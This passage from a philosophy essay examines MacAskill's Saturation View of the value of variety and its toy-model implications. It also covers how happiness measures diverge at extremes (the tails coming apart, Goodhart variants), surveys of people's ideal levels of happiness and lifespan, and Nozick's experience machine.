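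An agent that counts identical experiences only once can raise total value another way, by making trivial changes to duplicate lives. Suppose there are a million copies of a life worth 100, which together count for 100. If the agent adds twenty specks to the background of each life, each in one of two shades, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible patterns. That is enough to make all million lives different, which raises their total value to 100 million. Each new pattern counts for as much as a whole new life, even though nobody living those lives would care about the specks.

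Kent argues that value shouldn't jump like this. He distinguishes replication futility, on which running the same life again adds nothing, from replication inferiority, on which it adds less than a new life would. Whichever is true of exact copies should also be very nearly true of copies in which a pixel briefly changes shade. Stating such a rule requires a measure of the distance between any two lives. Kent doesn't supply one, and he urges caution, since a careless measure could imply that some existing group of people matters less because its members are alike. He suggests that any sensible measure would treat people alive today as, for all practical purposes, infinitely far apart.

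### How the Saturation View scores a world

MacAskill's proposal, the Saturation View, builds a value function around a distance measure:

1. Sort experiences into types by their qualities, such as whether they are joyful or awed, visual or tactile, simple or complex. How good an experience is doesn't count as part of its type.
2. Assign a distance to each pair of types. This arranges them in a landscape where similar types are close together. A further measure gives each region a size.
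3. Let each good experience add intensity, in proportion to its welfare, at its own type and at other types within a limited reach.
4. Convert the intensity at each point into illumination with a saturation function, a bounded function that rises ever more slowly.
5. Do the same separately for bad experiences.

The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s),

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point s, φ is the saturation function, μ measures the size of regions, and C(s) is the most value available at s. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. Each good experience brightens part of the wheel, but adds less where the wheel is already bright.

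A second copy or near-copy of a blissful experience therefore adds almost as much as the first, so the specks no longer matter. The curve depends on the total welfare near a type, regardless of how many beings share that welfare. Kent worried that a preference for variety would strengthen the utility monster's claims, because the monster is unique. But on the Saturation View, a monster with enough of one kind of pleasure saturates its own region. A single ecstasy would do the same if it were intense enough, even though nothing like it had happened before.

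### A landscape of nine types

MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three grid of types. The central cell covers barely good and barely bad experiences, with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, and the other eight cover the rest. An experience of an outer type spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. A corner type therefore contributes to four cells and an edge type to six, while the central type contributes only to its own. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so no world can score more than 9.

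The totals and scores below come from applying MacAskill's rules and are not his own figures. If one edge type holds 600 units of welfare, each of its six cells gets an intensity of 100, so the world scores 6 × 100/101, or about 5.94. If the 600 units are instead spread equally over the eight outer types, the central cell gets 125, each edge cell 75 and each corner cell 43.75, for a score of about 8.85.

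| Total welfare | All in one edge type | Equally over eight outer types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.558 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

The varied world is about 2 per cent better when there is little welfare and about 49 per cent better when there is a lot. So someone in a small world could hardly tell this function from the total view.

But the varied world needs only two types. Splitting the 600 units equally between two types on opposite edges lights all nine cells and gives a score of 8.853, slightly higher than with eight types. Two types are enough because the function rewards coverage, and together they cover this landscape. In MacAskill's full theory, each type reaches only a tiny part of a landscape with at least trillions of trillions of types, so covering it would take an enormous number of them. An agent would still have reason to find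 the most efficient set of types that together reached everything, and to fill the universe with copies of those.

### Barely good lives

In the toy model, a world of only barely good experiences adds value only in the central cell, so it scores less than 1 however many experiences it contains. The varied world in the table scores 8.85, which is higher than any such world can score, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false in this model. MacAskill calls this limit on barely good experiences low-welfare confinement and assumes it in the full theory too.

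The same assumption blocks Parfit's route to the Repugnant Conclusion, which repeatedly adds people and then evens out everyone's welfare. MacAskill accepts the evening-out step only if it preserves the types of experience in the world. Some types occur only at higher levels of welfare, so they would disappear if everyone's welfare fell to a barely good level.

One commenter on Forethought's newsletter points out that a life can be barely worth living because its great joys and great miseries almost cancel out. Such lives can contain every kind of joy. MacAskill accepts that a large enough population of them might be better than a smaller population of excellent lives, and doesn't find this repugnant. Whether others find it repugnant may depend on how the view counts the misery.

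### Suffering that stops counting

MacAskill imagines Diverse Hell, in which a vast number of people each suffer a distinctive form of torture, and Uniform Hell, in which the same number of people are all copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse. JKM, who doesn't share it, asks whether it would be better to alternate between the worst possible torture and a slightly milder one, or to have only the milder one forever. JKM prefers only the milder one, but that option also involves less pain, so this preference is a problem only for someone who thinks variety makes torture better.

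A more serious problem arises if bad experiences saturate too, because adding misery to enough similar misery then hardly makes the world worse. On this view, adding a huge amount of torture together with one barely good life can be better than doing nothing. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

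An agent could exploit this. Suppose a world in the nine-cell toy model has 600 units of pleasure spread equally over the outer types and 599.9 units of pain in one corner type. Pleasure exceeds pain by only 0.1, but the pain reaches only four cells and subtracts 3.97, so the world scores 4.88. A world with 6 units of pleasure and no pain scores 3.49. So when suffering can't be avoided, the agent gets a higher score if the suffering is all of one type.

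In his replies to readers, MacAskill suggests a variant in which all bad experiences belong to a single type that reaches the whole landscape. Varied torture is then no worse than the same amount of uniform torture. The agent's trick also fails, because the world with 599.9 units of pain now scores about −0.02. But unrelated kinds of suffering then reduce how much one another count, so the first appearance of a new form of agony would count for very little if the world already contained enough of the older forms.

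The disvalue of suffering could instead grow without limit, but then fanaticism returns for bad outcomes. A near-certainty of utopia with a minuscule chance of sufficiently vast suffering would be worse than certain enormous suffering. MacAskill argues that if people maximise expected value, any function with a floor can let a small good outweigh vast additional suffering. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or already full of suffering. One option adds a barely good life if it is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. If disvalue has a floor and the full universe contains enough suffering, you should choose that option over doing nothing. This is a fair reply to people who accept bounded functions, but a total utilitarian can treat it as another reason to reject such functions.

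### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks that Homogeneity is obviously the better world. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's life better. We could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but the variety benefits nobody. Thornley cites Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, which says that what matters is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

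The objection is sharper in a case where two people, A and B, are in sealed rooms and neither knows that the other exists. In one world, A has a foot massage and B eats a wonderful meal. In another, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so nobody is better off in either world, yet on the Saturation View the first is better. A critic of the view argues that this makes sense only if we imagine a spectator who sees into both rooms and enjoys the contrast. The critic calls this spectator a "reified referent", meaning someone who exists only in our way of talking but whose preferences we count anyway.

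MacAskill replies that variety is valuable as a feature of the world as a whole, and that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life makes some of her moments worse than they could be, and that objecting on behalf of those moments would misunderstand what makes the whole life good. But a single person lives through all of those moments and can prefer the varied sequence, whereas nobody lives all the lives in a universe. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, we might all be living one life. That would answer the objection, but few people will believe it unless they already accept his view.

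The imagined spectator is also a problem for other axiologies, since nobody experiences the sum or average of everyone's welfare. But in a fixed group of people, total welfare can rise only if someone gains, whereas on the Saturation View a world can improve even when nobody does. Anyone who thinks one world can be better than another only by being better for someone should therefore reject the view. People who already think an unseen forest has value of its own have less reason to object.

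### Rare lives and common ones

A reader named Vitalik worried that valuing variety could favor inequality. Suppose a billion people live equally good lives of much the same kind, and some extra resources become available. Making one person a wealthy tycoon may be better than sharing the resources out, because there are no tycoons yet. MacAskill answers that welfare isn't part of an experience's type, so making someone richer or happier adds variety only if her life also becomes different in kind. Between worlds with the same variety, inequality is never an advantage. But great wealth tends to change what a life contains, so the worry remains in many realistic cases. MacAskill accepts this, just as someone who values art might prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal world without any.

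If the view applied to whole lives, it would also favour helping eccentrics over people with ordinary lives, even if the eccentrics were already better off and would benefit less. MacAskill therefore prefers to apply it to experiences, so an eccentric's enjoyment of a common meal counts as a common experience. But the view still favours rare experiences. Another commenter on Forethought's newsletter objects that giving one person the first M&M ever eaten could be better than giving infinitely many people lives of perfect bliss, if such bliss were already common enough.

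The function does have this implication. Suppose one region of the landscape has an intensity of a million and another has an intensity of zero. On MacAskill's curve, further bliss in the first region can add at most about a millionth. A pleasure of 0.01 in the second region adds about a hundredth, which is ten thousand times as much.

### Lives elsewhere

The value of a new experience thus depends on what else exists, so the view violates separability. MacAskill thinks this is unavoidable for anyone who values variety, and that his view violates it less badly than its rivals. On the average view, as Tarsney and Thomas showed, any large background population can change how we should rank our options. On the Saturation View, only similar experiences affect the value of a new one. If the experiences of ancient Egyptians and distant aliens are different enough from ours, the value of our lives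 is added to the value of theirs.

Tobias Häberli replies to MacAskill that we probably can't find out whether distant aliens have experiences like ours, yet the answer could radically change the value of our actions. It also seems wrong to him that an extremely deep and happy life could be worth almost nothing because similar lives exist elsewhere.

MacAskill's answer is to make the curve almost straight until the number of similar experiences is very large. In one of his illustrations, it takes 10³⁶ copies to get more than halfway to the ceiling. A reader with an identical twin, who asked whether he now has less moral worth than other people, would then have hardly any less. But the same adjustment makes the view favor monoculture in more cases. Suppose one type yields 1 per cent more welfare per unit of resources than any other. If φ has the shape x/(x + 1) and 10³⁶ copies are needed to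 get halfway, an agent should make about 5 × 10³³ copies of that type before making anything else. If the accessible universe has room for fewer lives than that, the Saturation View implies that the agent should choose Homogeneity.

An infinite universe creates the opposite problem. If it contains every type infinitely often, the landscape is fully lit, and no one can make the world better or worse. Bostrom's argument against Unification is similar, and several readers raised this objection to MacAskill. He acknowledges we may well live in such a world, and leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. One more good experience in a fully lit region would then make the world better by an infinitely small amount.

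A less exotic reply is that someone who gives even a small probability to the universe being finite, with some kinds of lives not yet lived, can still compare her options, because they differ in that case. But what she should do then depends entirely on a possibility that she may think unlikely.

MacAskill claims that the Saturation View has an advantage over the total view here, because it gives every infinite world a definite value. But one of his complaints about the total view is that it can't rank an infinite population at +2 above one at +1. The Saturation View can't either if both populations light the same region, unless it uses hyperreal numbers.

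### Who draws the landscape

All these results depend on how large the regions are, how far experiences reach and how the types are arranged. MacAskill leaves open whether any of this has a basis outside the theory, and his first defence of low-welfare confinement is that it doesn't need one. The landscape represents which kinds of variety are worth having, and the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion is part of the evidence for how to draw it. That is a legitimate way to build a value function, but the function is then not independent evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion.

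MacAskill's other defence appeals to ordinary similarity. He suggests that creative insight and appreciation of the sublime can't be barely good, but sees no reason to think that many types of experience are only ever barely good. Lammens calls the assumption an ad hoc patch and finds it equally plausible that barely good lives are more diverse. MacAskill's examples are also doubtful. Solving a crossword clue seems to be a faint form of creative insight, and since welfare isn't part of an experience's type, it is hard to see why the faint form should belong to a different region.

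The ceiling also needs a separate justification. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter notes that a logarithm has diminishing returns but no upper limit. Suppose φ(x) = ln(1 + x) in the nine-cell toy model, and all nine cells have an intensity of 10¹². A world of barely good experiences would match this with an intensity of about 10¹⁰⁸ in the central cell, and any higher intensity would make it better. So valuing variety doesn't by itself avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill can reply that no number of copies of one excellent life seems better than a rich and varied world, which does support a ceiling for each type. But this is an intuition about unimaginably large numbers, and Broome thought we should replace such intuitions with theory.

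The landscape also includes experiences that no human has had. MacAskill says that a future with a wide diversity of joyful, human-inspired lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would lack alien or artificial forms of experience. The size of that fraction depends on how much of the landscape is unfamiliar, which we can't learn from human life. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea of such a landscape altogether. It argues that variety creates value as people discover in their own lives what is worth caring about, so no planner could measure and score the possibilities beforehand.

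Even with an agreed map, the view may permit the world it was meant to exclude. Another commenter on the newsletter imagines one life that contains friendship, romance, athletics, scholarship, art and every other major kind of valuable experience, and asks what would be wrong with copying it. If experiences are the units, as MacAskill prefers, perhaps nothing would be wrong. In the nine-cell toy model, a hundred identical lives with 0.75 units of welfare in each of the eight outer types total 600 units, spread equally. This world scores 8.85, the same as a world of 800 people who each specialise in one type. An ordinary human life is far too short to contain trillions of trillions of kinds of experience, but a long enough life could contain them, and a universe filled with copies of that life would score as well as one in which no two people were alike.

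## Happiness: measures that agree in ordinary lives and part at the extremes

The total view, the average view and the Saturation View all start from a number for how well a life or an experience goes. Researchers try to measure that number by asking people several different questions, and which country ranks highest depends on the question. The blogger Scott Alexander used this disagreement to explain why people who agree about ordinary right and wrong can want opposite things from an ideal future.

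### Four ways to find the happiest country

The World Happiness Report asks people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. Finland came first among 156 countries in 2018, and by March 2025 it had led for eight years running (*Finland Says It Can Teach Tourists to Be Happy. Challenge Accepted*, The New York Times, 2025). Co-author John Helliwell says the report examines the quality of people's lives, not their emotions (*Why the Finns don't want to be happy*, UBC News, 2018).

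Countries rank differently on other measures of well-being, several of which Frank Martela, a Finnish well-being researcher, describes in Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World*. Paraguay, Guatemala and Costa Rica lead on how much positive emotion people experience, with Finland far behind. Togo and Senegal were near the top when the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries by whether people felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning. In one comparison of depression rates, Finland had the second-highest rate among Western countries, after the United States, although other research puts it near the global average. Martela suggests that happiness may not be a single thing, only a set of separate dimensions.

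None of these countries is outside the familiar range, and a high national average doesn't require any extraordinary lives. Martela explains in *Is Finland really the happiest country?* that Finland leads because it has fewer extremely unhappy people, not because it has more extremely happy ones. If everyone in a country answers 8, the average is 8. If 70 per cent answer 10 and the rest answer 3, the average is 7.9, so that country ranks lower even though most of its people say they have the best possible life.

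### How easy cases can teach two concepts

Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, thinks we should keep the concept of happiness. He compares a millionaire who has a loving family and spends his days hiking and surfing to a prisoner with chronic pain in a maximum-security jail. Everyone agrees that the millionaire is happier, so the word must refer to something.

Alexander's explanation is that "happy" refers to a bundle of properties that usually occur together, each of which is itself a bundle. A child learns the word by hearing her parents call people like the millionaire happy and people like the prisoner sad. These examples don't determine whether she has learned a word for satisfaction with life, for good feelings or for some mixture of the two. She will still have an opinion about whether a satisfied Finn with few strong emotions is happier than a cheerful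 Costa Rican who is less satisfied. Alexander compares this to training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on examples that fit more than one rule.

He imagines two people who have learned slightly different concepts of happiness. One scores Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the other scores Finland at 4.5 and Costa Rica at 5. If they agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness, they may never notice the difference. Averaging the components of happiness would resolve the disagreement only if everyone could measure them and they were exactly equal in importance.

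A calculation shows how little the easy cases reveal. Suppose two measures of happiness have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that there is no linear relation between them. Suppose also that both follow the bell curve, and express them in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread around an average. The chance that the second measure reverses the first one's ranking of two people depends on how far apart the first measure puts them:

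| Gap on the first measure | Chance that the second reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 3 in a billion |
| 2 | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 | 7 per cent |
| 0.1 | 44 per cent |

If the prisoner and the millionaire are four standard deviations apart, a child would have to hear about hundreds of millions of such pairs before meeting one on which the measures disagreed. Alexander's 99.9 per cent corresponds to a gap of just over two standard deviations. When two people are nearly equal on the first measure, the second reverses their order almost half the time, whether their lives are mediocre or excellent. Only the size of the disagreements changes at the extremes.

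### How far the tails come apart

Alexander took his title from *Why the tails come apart*, a post by Gregory Lewis (2014), who wrote on LessWrong as Thrasymachus. Lewis asks why the best basketball players aren't the tallest and the best tennis players don't have the fastest serves. This pattern appears even when more is always better. Too much height or speed may do harm, but Lewis thinks the pattern is too common for that to be the general explanation.

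In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. If 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 will be at three. About 11 of those 500 should also be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, giving them a total of 5 or more. The 10 most intelligent people need just one standard deviation of conscientiousness to reach 5, but only one or two of them will have it. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group.

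The size of the gap follows from some geometry. On a graph of two correlated measures that follow the bell curve, points of equal frequency form an ellipse. If x and y are the two measures in standard deviations from their averages, and r is their correlation, the ellipse of radius k is

x² − 2rxy + y² = k²(1 − r²).

Solving for y gives y = rx ± √((1 − r²)(k² − x²)). The square root has no real value when x is greater than k, so the highest x on the ellipse is k. At that point the root is zero and y = rk. By symmetry, the highest y on the ellipse is also k. Friendly, Monette and Fox (2013), in *Elliptical Insights*, trace this geometry to Francis Galton's 1886 study of the heights of parents and their children. With a correlation of 0.9:

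| Radius k | Highest first measure | Second measure at that point | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 30 | 27 | 3 |

At k = 30 the shortfall is 3 standard deviations, about the distance from an average person to the happiest person in seven hundred. But the second measure is still at 90 per cent of its own maximum, as it is at every radius. Lewis's own example has a weaker correlation, in which someone 4 standard deviations above average on one measure is expected to be only 2 above on the other. He calls this an R-square of 0.5, but r is 0.5, so the first measure accounts for a quarter of the variance in the second.

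Two people with different concepts of happiness could therefore disagree about which extraordinary life was best, and the difference in value between their choices would grow with k. Yet each would think the other's choice was excellent. Even if r were only 0.1, the best life by one measure would be above average by the other. Diverging tails can explain why two theories have different ideal worlds, but not why one theory's ideal would be terrible by the other's standard.

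Diverging tails may not explain all the country rankings. National income helps to explain how people evaluate their lives, and Martela suggests that people in richer countries report less meaning because they are less religious. Life evaluation and meaning may therefore be negatively correlated across countries, and if they are, Togo's high rank for meaning is not an example of diverging tails. The two measures could still agree within each country. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* gives a similar example, in which less religious countries tend to be healthier but religious people within rich countries often live longer.

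### When the correlation itself breaks down

Alexander recognises that his metaphor has limits, because from a religious point of view a universe of nervous tissue in permanent euphoria is an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. He therefore turns to a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories similarly agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. But taken far enough, he says, utilitarianism recommends tiling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality recommends singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

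The map shows that the theories diverge, and a distinction from work on Goodhart's law helps explain why. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen when someone selects for a proxy, M, to achieve a goal, G.

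In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant identify this with the tails coming apart. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, the correlation between M and G is about 0.9, and the expected value of G is 0.8 times M. The option with the highest M will then probably yield less than M, but it is still the best choice, however high M is.

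In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high values of a measure leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

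Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In the first, people fit too simple a model because the terms they leave out are small in the cases they observe. For example, they might use V = x when the true function is V = x(1 − x/200). In the second, a model that is right for the observed cases fails elsewhere because a different process operates there. Wind speed, for instance, has one relationship to height near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer.

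A limit on resources can also break the correlation. Suppose pleasure (x) and meaning (y) are measured in standard deviations from the average and have a correlation of 0.9. Ordinary lives lie within three standard deviations of the average, but physical limits allow any life for which x² + y² is at most 900. No ordinary life comes near this limit, so the limit doesn't affect the data. An agent maximising pleasure will choose x = 30 and y = 0, although extrapolating from the correlation gives y = 27. The most pleasant possible life has only average meaning. If some ways of producing pleasure destroy meaning, y can fall far below average.

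Even without such a break, the 90 per cent figure depends on the kind of error in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. If such large differences are common enough, further optimisation can be useless or harmful. For example, suppose a measure of happiness is accurate except in one life in a million, where it adds a random amount of up to a million standard deviations. Hardly anyone would notice the errors in ordinary use. But someone who chose the highest score among a billion lives would almost certainly choose one of the mismeasured lives, which would be about as likely to be below average in happiness as above it.

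Moral theories often diverge for a simpler reason. Giving to the poor reduces suffering and also obeys a religious command, so two theories with different aims recommend the same act. An agent that can make hedonium can raise the utilitarian's total without giving to the poor, and so without obeying the command. This is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, in which someone intervenes to raise a measure and so changes its relationship to the goal.

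Their framework assumes that one quantity is the goal and the other a proxy. A utilitarian can say that religious rules are a proxy that eventually fails to track happiness, and a believer can say that happiness is a proxy that eventually fails to track devotion. The distinction between goal and proxy explains how the two could agree for centuries and then disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

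### Staying where the theories agree

The same conflict can occur within one person. Alexander says his own intuitions tell him to follow all his moral ideas at once, so every outcome beyond the point where they diverge repels him. He thinks it is a mercy that people have mostly stayed in situations where their moral ideas agree.

A reader replying to *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* on LessWrong has a policy of answering "mu", a Zen way of rejecting the question, when a thought experiment offers two repugnant extremes. The reader sees the real task as keeping the world in the region where acceptable choices exist and gradually enlarging that region.

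This is sensible advice for nearly everyone, since few people have the power to bring about a degenerate extreme. It also gives people a reason to distrust a plan that only one theory recommends. But the region of agreement is smaller than the advice suggests, because moral theories already disagree about abortion and eating animals. Another reader argues that technology has been moving people out of this region since about 1800, and gives factory farming as an example.

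An agent with enough power can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose, because leaving the world alone is also an option, and how good it is depends on the theory. If the agent could create a trillion happy people and doesn't, this is an enormous loss on the total view, but someone who thinks it wrong to create people will approve. A third reader suggests that an AI could maintain a world and defend it from outside interference without optimising what happens inside, but adds that it is unclear how to build such an AI. Its designers would also have to decide what counts as interference.

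A more precise proposal in the same discussion is to collect a set of value functions, scale them so that they roughly agree about familiar cases, and choose the option whose lowest expected score is highest. Suppose three functions give these scores:

| Future | Hedonist | Religious | Opposed to expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present world | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A larger, happier civilisation | 20 | 15 | −10 |
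| Hedonium | 1,000 | −500 | −500 |
| Endless hymns | −500 | 1,000 | −500 |

With only the first two functions, the rule selects the larger, happier civilisation, which scores at least 15 on both. Many people would welcome that result, although a hedonist would object to giving up 98 per cent of the available value. Adding the third function makes the rule select the present world instead.

Infinitely many functions fit the familiar cases, so for almost any large change, at least one of them will assign it a low value. An agent that took all of them into account would never leave the familiar range. If it considered only the plausible ones, it would need a way to judge which functions are plausible outside that range, and the rule was meant to make that judgment unnecessary. The rule also doesn't guarantee anything as good as the present world if the present world can't last.

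### Whether there is an answer to find

Alexander says that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think that ethics depends on our conception of morality. A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can say that there is a right answer even where people's concepts diverge. Before modern chemistry, two people who recognised gold by its colour and weight might have disagreed about whether an unfamiliar yellow metal was gold, but the answer depended on the metal's atoms, not on their concepts. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether satisfaction or good feeling contributes more to a life, even if the way people learned the word "happy" didn't determine it.

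But a realist still needs a way to discover that fact, and moral philosophers have nothing like the chemist's tests. The realist also has to assume that words like "happiness" refer to something real. One reader of Alexander's essay compares us to a robot whose goal is to eliminate blue cells from a grid, in a world that isn't a grid.

Other readers dispute whether subjectivists are as lost as Alexander fears. One argues that Alexander must have a moral system, because his disgust at both extremes has to come from one. Another replies that a person can reject an immediate reaction after reflection, and that her considered answer might depend on something as irrelevant as her mood. There may then be no fact about which of two worlds she thinks is better. She might be unable to say whether a world containing both happy and miserable people is better than an empty one, but still be sure that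 the first world would be better with fewer miserable people and more happy ones. Even far outside the familiar range, people who can't agree whether a galaxy of hedonium is worth anything can still agree that adding torture would make it worse.

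## What people choose when nothing limits them

If a good is free and has no side effects, anyone whose value function keeps rising, even towards a ceiling, should take as much of it as possible. Only a function that eventually falls, like V = x(1 − x/200), gives a person a reason to want less. When psychologists asked thousands of people how much they would take, most wanted less than the maximum.

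### Ideal lives in 27 countries

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then repeated the survey with 5,650 people in 27. The abstract gives the second sample as 6,239, the number before the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or didn't live in the right country. Participants rated their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100, and wrote down their ideal IQ and lifespan.

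In the second study, national averages across the five rated goods ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico, and most were between 70 and 80. In the first, more than a third of participants chose 100 for health, but fewer than a tenth did for happiness. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a magic pill of eternal youth. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* gives the median ideal IQ as about 130. The paper itself reports a mean of 122.5 for the first study.

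Some people wanted far more than these averages show. Hornsey and colleagues lowered every ideal IQ above 228, the highest ever recorded, to 228. This changed only 0.3 per cent of answers in the first study, but those were the answers furthest outside the familiar range. When offered eternal youth, 29.3 per cent of people wanted to live forever, so the mean ideal lifespan was infinite. The national medians were also unstable. Peru's rose from 150 years in the first study to 500 in the second, while China's fell from about 200 to 120. This could happen if some people want a slightly longer life and others an extremely long one, in which case the median describes neither group well.

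The researchers predicted lower ideals in what they call holistic cultures, which they identified by the influence of Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. The prediction held for the five rated goods, whose ideal levels averaged 74 in holistic cultures and 80 elsewhere in the first study, and 72 and 78 in the second. The median ideal lifespan, assuming eternal youth, was 100 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere. The difference in ideal IQ was 8 points in the first study and 3 in the second. Culture explained only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation between people on the rated goods, and made no reliable difference to the overall level of morality, security and similar goods that people wanted for their society.

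Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue that wanting as much happiness as possible is especially typical of Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies. PsyPost reports that they surveyed 13,546 people in 61 countries. Hornsey's data don't fit this claim well, since the four highest averages came from Mexico, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia, while Germany, Sweden and France were all below 75. But those averages cover five goods, and Krys and colleagues write only about happiness.

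### Reasons to stop at 75

The labels on the scales may explain many of the answers. For happiness, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", so a person who wants to be able to grieve for her father can't choose it. For self-esteem, 100 meant "100% unshakeable self-esteem", which sounds like a fault. For pleasure, 100 meant continuous pleasure. Someone could choose 75 on the happiness or pleasure scale because she wants some variety in her life, and still want her best moments to be as ecstatic as possible. These scales don't measure how intense people want their pleasure to be, so the answers don't show whether people would want the extreme amounts of pleasure that hedonium involves.

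Health is a useful check, because complete health has no obvious drawback. Most people still chose less than 100. *Too healthy for your own good?*, an article on the life-extension site Lifespan.io, calls this flabbergasting. Perhaps some participants took 100 to mean something superhuman, or thought occasional illness helps people appreciate being well. Others may avoid the ends of scales.

Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons to think that habits in using rating scales don't explain their results. The cultural difference also appeared in the written answers about IQ and lifespan. It didn't appear in the ratings of society, which used the same kind of scale. And people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by the researchers' definition, had high ideals. These are good evidence that the cultural difference is real, but they don't rule out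 a habit that people everywhere share, which would lower all the averages. The written answers are some evidence against such a habit, but the IQ question came with a diagram that labelled 130 "above average intelligence", and the median answer was about 130.

The researchers partly tested only one explanation, fear of side effects, by asking about lifespan with and without eternal youth. Removing old age added 30 years to the median, so fear of decline clearly matters. But a person who stays young may still expect to outlive her friends or run out of things to do. The researchers didn't ask about the other goods with their drawbacks removed.

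In an essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Hornsey suggests that participants may be rational and have accurate intuitions about how to live well. He cites evidence that apparently good traits can harm well-being at very high levels. If participants were thinking of such harms, their answers reflect the effects of a good in ordinary life and don't show whether more of it would be better without those effects. Intelligence is also valuable largely as a means, so someone who is already clever enough for everything she wants to do has little reason to ask for more, whatever the shape of her value function for pleasure or knowledge.

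Fight Aging!'s *A Failure of the Imagination when it comes to Human Longevity* attributes the modest lifespans to a lack of imagination. People who can't picture a life of a thousand years may well choose a number close to the lives they know. But people who can picture it and don't want it might give the same answer, and the survey did not measure how well participants imagined the offer. The effect of social norms is also hard to isolate. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that in holistic cultures, wanting the maximum for oneself might seem immature or hubristic. A norm of personal modesty would explain why the cultural difference disappeared when people rated society, but the researchers acknowledge that people may just have found those questions harder.

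If people really do want only 75 per cent of these goods, that is evidence against the assumption that everyone maximises. But it concerns what people want for themselves, near the familiar range, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a universe of bliss would be good. A hedonist can say that people are wrong about what is best for them, or that they accept some sadness because they expect it to make the rest of their lives happier.

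### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. If only pleasure is good for a person, and the machine provides more of it than real life, the answer should be yes. People usually say no, and many philosophers have taken this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

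Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked 79 students in New Zealand a version of the question, and 66 preferred reality. But people might refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may doubt that it would work, feel responsible for their families, or recoil from the tank. They may also have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

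Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias in 2010 by reversing the choice. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard varied the real life you would return to and gave each version to about 24 students. Someone who valued reality above everything would leave whatever that life was like. But 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half stayed when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

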